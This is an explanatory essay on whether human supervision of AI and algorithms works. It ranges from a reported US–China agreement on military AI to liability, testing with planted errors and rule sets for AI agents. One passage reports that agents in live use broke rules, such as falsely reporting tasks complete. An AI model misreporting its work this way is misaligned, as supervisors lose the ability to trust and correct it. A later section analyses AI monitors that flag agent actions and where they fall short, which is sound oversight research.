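Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", then as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Under the second description, an army could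 let AI decide alone about smaller attacks.

The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that China's account of the meeting did say the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase sounds stronger than Bessent's, but it is about AI in general and contains no specific commitment on weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

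An earlier agreement was narrower and stated more clearly which decision a human had to make. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in a written statement, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This agreement didn't provide for inspections either. Both countries declined to join a broader declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports.

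As Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, an officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in ten minutes would count as human involvement. The two governments could make the agreement more useful by writing down which decisions it covers and what the human has to know and do. Inspectors would still struggle to verify compliance, because a weapon that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to set up in September, which might help after an accident. If an autonomous drone crossed a border by mistake, one government could use the channel to tell the other that nobody had ordered an attack.

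## What should happen where nobody can supervise well?

An officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes has six seconds for each, and a rule requiring human approval doesn't add any time. Other supervisors have enough time but are worse at the task than the system they check. AI agents may take so many small actions that nobody could review them all. Organisations often appoint a supervisor in such cases anyway and treat that person as a safeguard.

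### Green's objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

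An agency can avoid the first kind of rule by having somebody sign. Discretion often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct at three times the true rate. Meaningful input is supposed to come from understanding the system and not relying on it too much, but Green finds that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs and that training reduces automation bias without removing it.

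Green's other objection is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the sentence before it because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, the court has to decide whether it is good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion doesn't answer that question.

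This second objection would hold even if supervision worked perfectly. A police officer who caught every false match would still help run a system that tracks people across a city, and the officer's success would make the system harder to oppose.

### Evidence before use

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. They would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning no amount of accuracy or supervision could make it acceptable. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. For other uses, they would ask how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be.

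| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with light supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must show in advance that the combination improves decisions. Researchers could first run inexpensive experiments with lay people to find problems, then repeat them with the staff who would do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Michigan's unemployment agency would very likely have failed such a test, since its fraud accusations were wrong 44% of the time even after human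 review.

The agency would then publish its case and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council has discussed their report in public and approved it. A council could still approve a popular but harmful system. Private banks have no council to ask, so a regulator would probably have to take on this role for them.

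Researchers who are more hopeful about supervision reply that it often fails because organisations design it badly. Sterz and colleagues think it can work when supervisors have real power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. Faas and colleagues, who held the design workshops mentioned earlier, call the design of the supervisor's job "overlooked but critical". Green also cites some evidence that supervision can work. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate.

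The claim that people can't supervise algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. It also covers only judgements about individual outputs, not the monitoring of results across many cases. But Green is right that agencies should have to prove that supervision works. An agency that has designed the supervisor's job well can run an experiment and show the result, while the people it makes decisions about can't.

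### Blaming the nearest person

A supervisor who can't prevent errors may still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control. The term alludes to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. According to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

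One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same pattern in current uses of AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for a patient, the nurse who now has to catch such mistakes gets the blame.

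After the wrongful arrest in Detroit described in the previous section, the three companies behind the facial recognition system immediately blamed the investigators. The police chief called their work "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet by the chief's own estimate, the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives have to reject 24 matches for every one that is right. They should have investigated more thoroughly, as Green accepts, but the chief and the companies chose to give them such a system.

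Supervisors may not notice when they have lost control. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. In the other nine, the AI always left the right action available, so people with one action made better decisions, but they felt less responsible for the crash. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six and were not significantly more accurate.

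A supervisor's sense of responsibility is therefore a poor guide to how much control they have. A company could leave its supervisors a small choice that makes them feel responsible without making anyone safer. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

### Humanwashing

Companies can also use a supervisor to reassure customers. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply the term to flattering claims about human involvement, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They blame part of the problem on the phrase "human in the loop". A person in the control loop of a remotely operated machine receives information from its sensors and sends back commands, but a colleague who asks to be kept in the loop only wants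 information. A vendor can use the phrase when a person merely receives the system's outputs, and let customers assume that the person controls them.

They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what the evidence is. If the person has no evident effect, they say, the claim is probably humanwashing. This is a good question to ask a vendor, but the conclusion is a little too quick, because someone who stands by for a rare breakdown may have no visible effect for years and still be worth employing. In that case, the vendor should be able to show how the person performed in drills.

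The law can encourage humanwashing by treating a decision more leniently when a human takes part. Colorado's presumption about scores partly removes this incentive. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's planned AI Liability Directive would have created the same incentive, because it would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

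### Who should answer for a failure?

Suppose an update makes a bank's credit model misread employment dates. The software company didn't test the update, the bank has cut the time for each file to one minute, and the loan officer doesn't open the file at all. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the others'. On this view, the company, the bank and the loan officer can each be fully answerable for the same harm, rather than each bearing a third of the responsibility.

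Someone who is answerable owes the affected person an explanation, but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. The bank might show that it took every reasonable precaution and still owe the customer an explanation of what went wrong. Who deserves blame depends on who could have prevented the error. The officer could have opened the file, but only the bank could have allowed more time, and only the software company could have tested the update. If the officer had opened the file and missed the error in the one minute allowed, most of the blame would move to the bank and the software company.

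Compensation is a separate matter. The EU has no special liability law for AI, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt its revised Product Liability Directive. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), courts will be able to presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This will help a patient injured by a faulty device, but not someone who only loses money through a wrongful loan refusal, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

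*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes strict liability for the humans who configure AI agents, which means they would have to pay for harm even if they were careful. The aim is to stop firms from avoiding responsibility by citing an agent's supposed reasoning. This would encourage caution, but the person who configures an agent may be a junior engineer following instructions. The liability should therefore fall on the organisation, so that the engineer isn't blamed for failures they had little control over.

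### Do heavier penalties improve supervision?

Penalties can make people rely less on AI, although that isn't always an improvement. In the model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a person and an AI each have a skill level between 0 and 1. Someone with skill s who works alone suffers a loss of (1 − s)², and delegating to an AI with skill a costs (1 − a)². If somebody detects the AI's work, which happens with probability q, the loss rises to 1 − a. The expected loss from delegating is then

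(1 − q)(1 − a)² + q(1 − a)

If the AI's skill is 0.9 and there is no penalty for delegating, delegating gives a loss of 0.01, so only people with a skill above 0.9 have a reason to work alone. With a penalty and a 50% chance of detection, the loss from delegating rises to 0.055, and anyone with a skill above about 0.77 does better alone. Working alone gives them more practice, which protects their skill. But a person with a skill of 0.8 now decides alone, with a loss of 0.04 instead of the 0.01 from delegating without a penalty. The penalty makes sense if the organisation will need that person's skill later, but does harm if it mainly wants accurate decisions now.

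Fining supervisors for each error they miss would make them override more readily and spoil more correct outputs, unless they were also penalized for wrong overrides.

Bauer models penalties that a provider accepts in a contract, and does not consider fines on individual supervisors. A client can't easily see whether a provider's human backup is any good. A provider could show confidence in it by promising to pay an amount L if the service fails and the client can prove it. If the contract is worth v and the chance of proof is θ, the promise fully compensates the client only if

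L ≥ v/θ

For a contract worth 100,000 and a 50% chance of proof, L has to be at least 200,000. The provider must also be able to pay that much, and a court must be willing to enforce payment.

Since 2015, English courts have enforced such penalties unless they are out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. Bauer assumes keeping a capable human backup could count as such an interest. But clients will pay for a backup only if promises to pay large penalties let them tell good providers from bad ones, and courts will enforce those promises only if there is a backup worth protecting. The market can therefore settle into a state where courts award only the actual loss and no provider can prove its backup is real, or one where courts enforce penalties of several times the loss and good providers can stand out.

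With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is a promised payment of about 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdraw cover and providers go too long without being able to credibly promise that much, the market falls into the worse state and stays there even after cover returns. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026.

A computer has checked the model's core logic, so the main doubts concern its legal assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised an interest in human backup. The figures also come from calibration, not measured behaviour. A useful practical point from the model is that a client learns nothing from a heavy penalty if the provider can't pay it or a court won't enforce it.

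### Testing whether supervision works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies with the AI Act's rules on supervision. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that somebody has told the supervisor about automation bias. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box and still miss most errors. Researchers can instead test whether supervisors catch wrong outputs, which costs much more, and they may have to repeat the test whenever the software or the staff change.

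Some requirements are hard to test. Under the Act, supervisors should "remain aware" of automation bias, but there is no agreed way to measure that awareness. They should also prevent unfairness, although fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Standards bodies are working on the details. Langer and colleagues warn that until these are settled, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, which would be used where a checklist leaves doubt.

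Planting errors is the most direct experiment. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The bank could mix 30 past refusals it knows were wrong into a loan officer's files. If the officer catches 18, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be from about 42% to 75%.

A high score can also mislead if errors are much more common in the test than in normal work, because people who expect errors look harder for them. But a realistic error rate makes the test much longer. If the 30 errors make up a fifth of the test, the officer reads 150 files, which takes about 38 hours at fifteen minutes each. At a realistic 1%, the officer has to read 3,000 files, which takes 750 hours. The bank could spread the realistic test over several officers and many months of ordinary work, but it would then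 learn more about the team than about any one person.

Real past errors make a better test than invented ones. A forged payslip is easy to plant, but the model's own mistakes tend to occur in confusing cases, where a person may struggle too. But nobody can plant a kind of error that is still undiscovered. When a system outperforms every available expert, the organisation may not know which of its outputs are wrong. It can then test with only those cases whose outcome later became clear.

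Catching an error in a test also doesn't prove that the bank would act on it, so the test should follow some overrides through to see whether the letter changes. To test for discrimination, the bank could plant pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex and give each file in a pair to a different officer.

### Setting limits before an AI agent acts

AI agents are harder to supervise because there may be no single decision to review. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) cites concerns that the AI Act's supervision duty may be fundamentally incompatible with systems designed to act independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers it impossible to approve every action an agent takes during a long task. A supervisor who monitors the agent instead of approving each action needs a way to tell bad actions from merely unusual ones.

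Baum and colleagues propose that people do most of their supervising before the agent starts. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers routine emails and accepts or declines meetings. It handles dozens of messages an hour, and spending a minute checking each of 40 messages would take her 40 minutes of every hour. She could also miss the most important problem if she checked them one by one. Each meeting the agent declines may look reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week they could lose most of their supervision meetings.

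She therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a case over to her. For example, the agent could be free to decline journalists but have to ask her before declining the same student twice. Every week she reads a record of what it did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda.

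The agent also has to follow the agenda. A technical block on sending files from a certain folder is safer than an instruction to keep unpublished papers confidential. The provider has to build in such controls, keep records that a busy person can read, and make sure revisions take effect quickly.

Under this proposal, the supervisor is normally the person who delegates the work on the deployer's behalf. The provider must make supervision possible and could supply a default agenda. It is unclear whether a deployer that writes its own agenda might change the system enough for the AI Act to treat the deployer as the provider. Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to a single person who delegates, and leave institutions for later work. In a bank, the supervisor should probably be someone who can set lending policy, such as the risk manager, because a loan officer has no authority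 to decide what the agent may do.

Baum and colleagues admit that an agenda can easily become paperwork that nobody uses. Agents also break rules, and Baum and colleagues cite a study of agents in live use that found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it wasn't. A supervisor therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends records that the surrounding software makes automatically while the agent works. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their conditions, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

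### Letting AI systems do part of the watching

A second AI system can read every action an agent takes, which no person could do, and block the suspicious ones or send them to a human. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The second system flags 90 of the harmful actions and mistakenly flags 1% of the others. A person gets 1,089 alerts, of which about one in twelve is genuine. Checking them at two minutes each takes about 36 hours, which is feasible for a small team. Reading all 100,000 actions at the same rate would take more than 3,300 hours.

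The person still has to find out what the second system misses, for example by reading a random sample of unflagged actions. With only ten harmful actions among nearly 99,000, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, so planted errors are useful here too.

The second system also adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In Bauer's model, a client is less likely to prove a failure when the system that checks the work is built on the same AI model as the system that produced it. For example, if this overlap cuts the chance of proof by 40%, from 85% to 51%, the amount the provider has to promise rises from about 1.2 times the value of the contract to almost twice. An organisation should therefore ask which model the second system uses, and keep a person in charge of deciding what counts as harmful.

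### Restrict, automate openly or do without

If tests show that nobody can supervise a system well, the organisation can restrict its use to cases where errors do little damage. The bank could let the model approve small loans and leave large ones to people. Restrictions also suit systems that act too fast for anyone to follow. A trading program can stop automatically after it has lost a set amount, so that a person has time to find out why. Whoever sets that amount should be accountable for it.

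Automating openly means telling people that a machine decides, giving them reasons and letting them appeal. It works best for decisions that need little discretion and the organisation can reverse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 40% of the wrongly refused customers and 10% of the rightly refused customers appeal. If the reviewer is as accurate as the loan officer in the earlier example, the two options compare as follows.

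| | Wrong refusals corrected (of 50) | Right refusals reversed (of 950) | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer reviews every refusal | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| The officer reviews only appeals | 12 | 9.5 | 47.5 |

Appeals produce far fewer errors because they direct the officer to cases that are more likely to be wrong. But 38 customers remain wrongly refused, compared with 20 under full review, and some may never have known they could appeal. Green similarly objects that appeals burden people the decision has already harmed. Open automation therefore doesn't suit refusals that could make someone lose their home. It also has to be lawful, as Uber's fine shows.

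The last option is to do without the system. This is the right choice when a mistake could do serious and permanent harm, nobody would notice it in time, and no restriction would contain it. It is also right for uses that would be unjust even if the system made no mistakes.

If a bank gives up a model because nobody can supervise it well, its staff have to make the decisions instead, and they may make more mistakes. For example, if the model is wrong about 1% of applicants and the staff about 8%, going back to the staff adds 70 errors per 1,000 decisions. The model could still be the worse choice if its few errors did much more harm or fell mostly on one group. To check, the bank could run the model for a year without acting on its recommendations, then compare them with what the staff decided and what happened to the loans they made.
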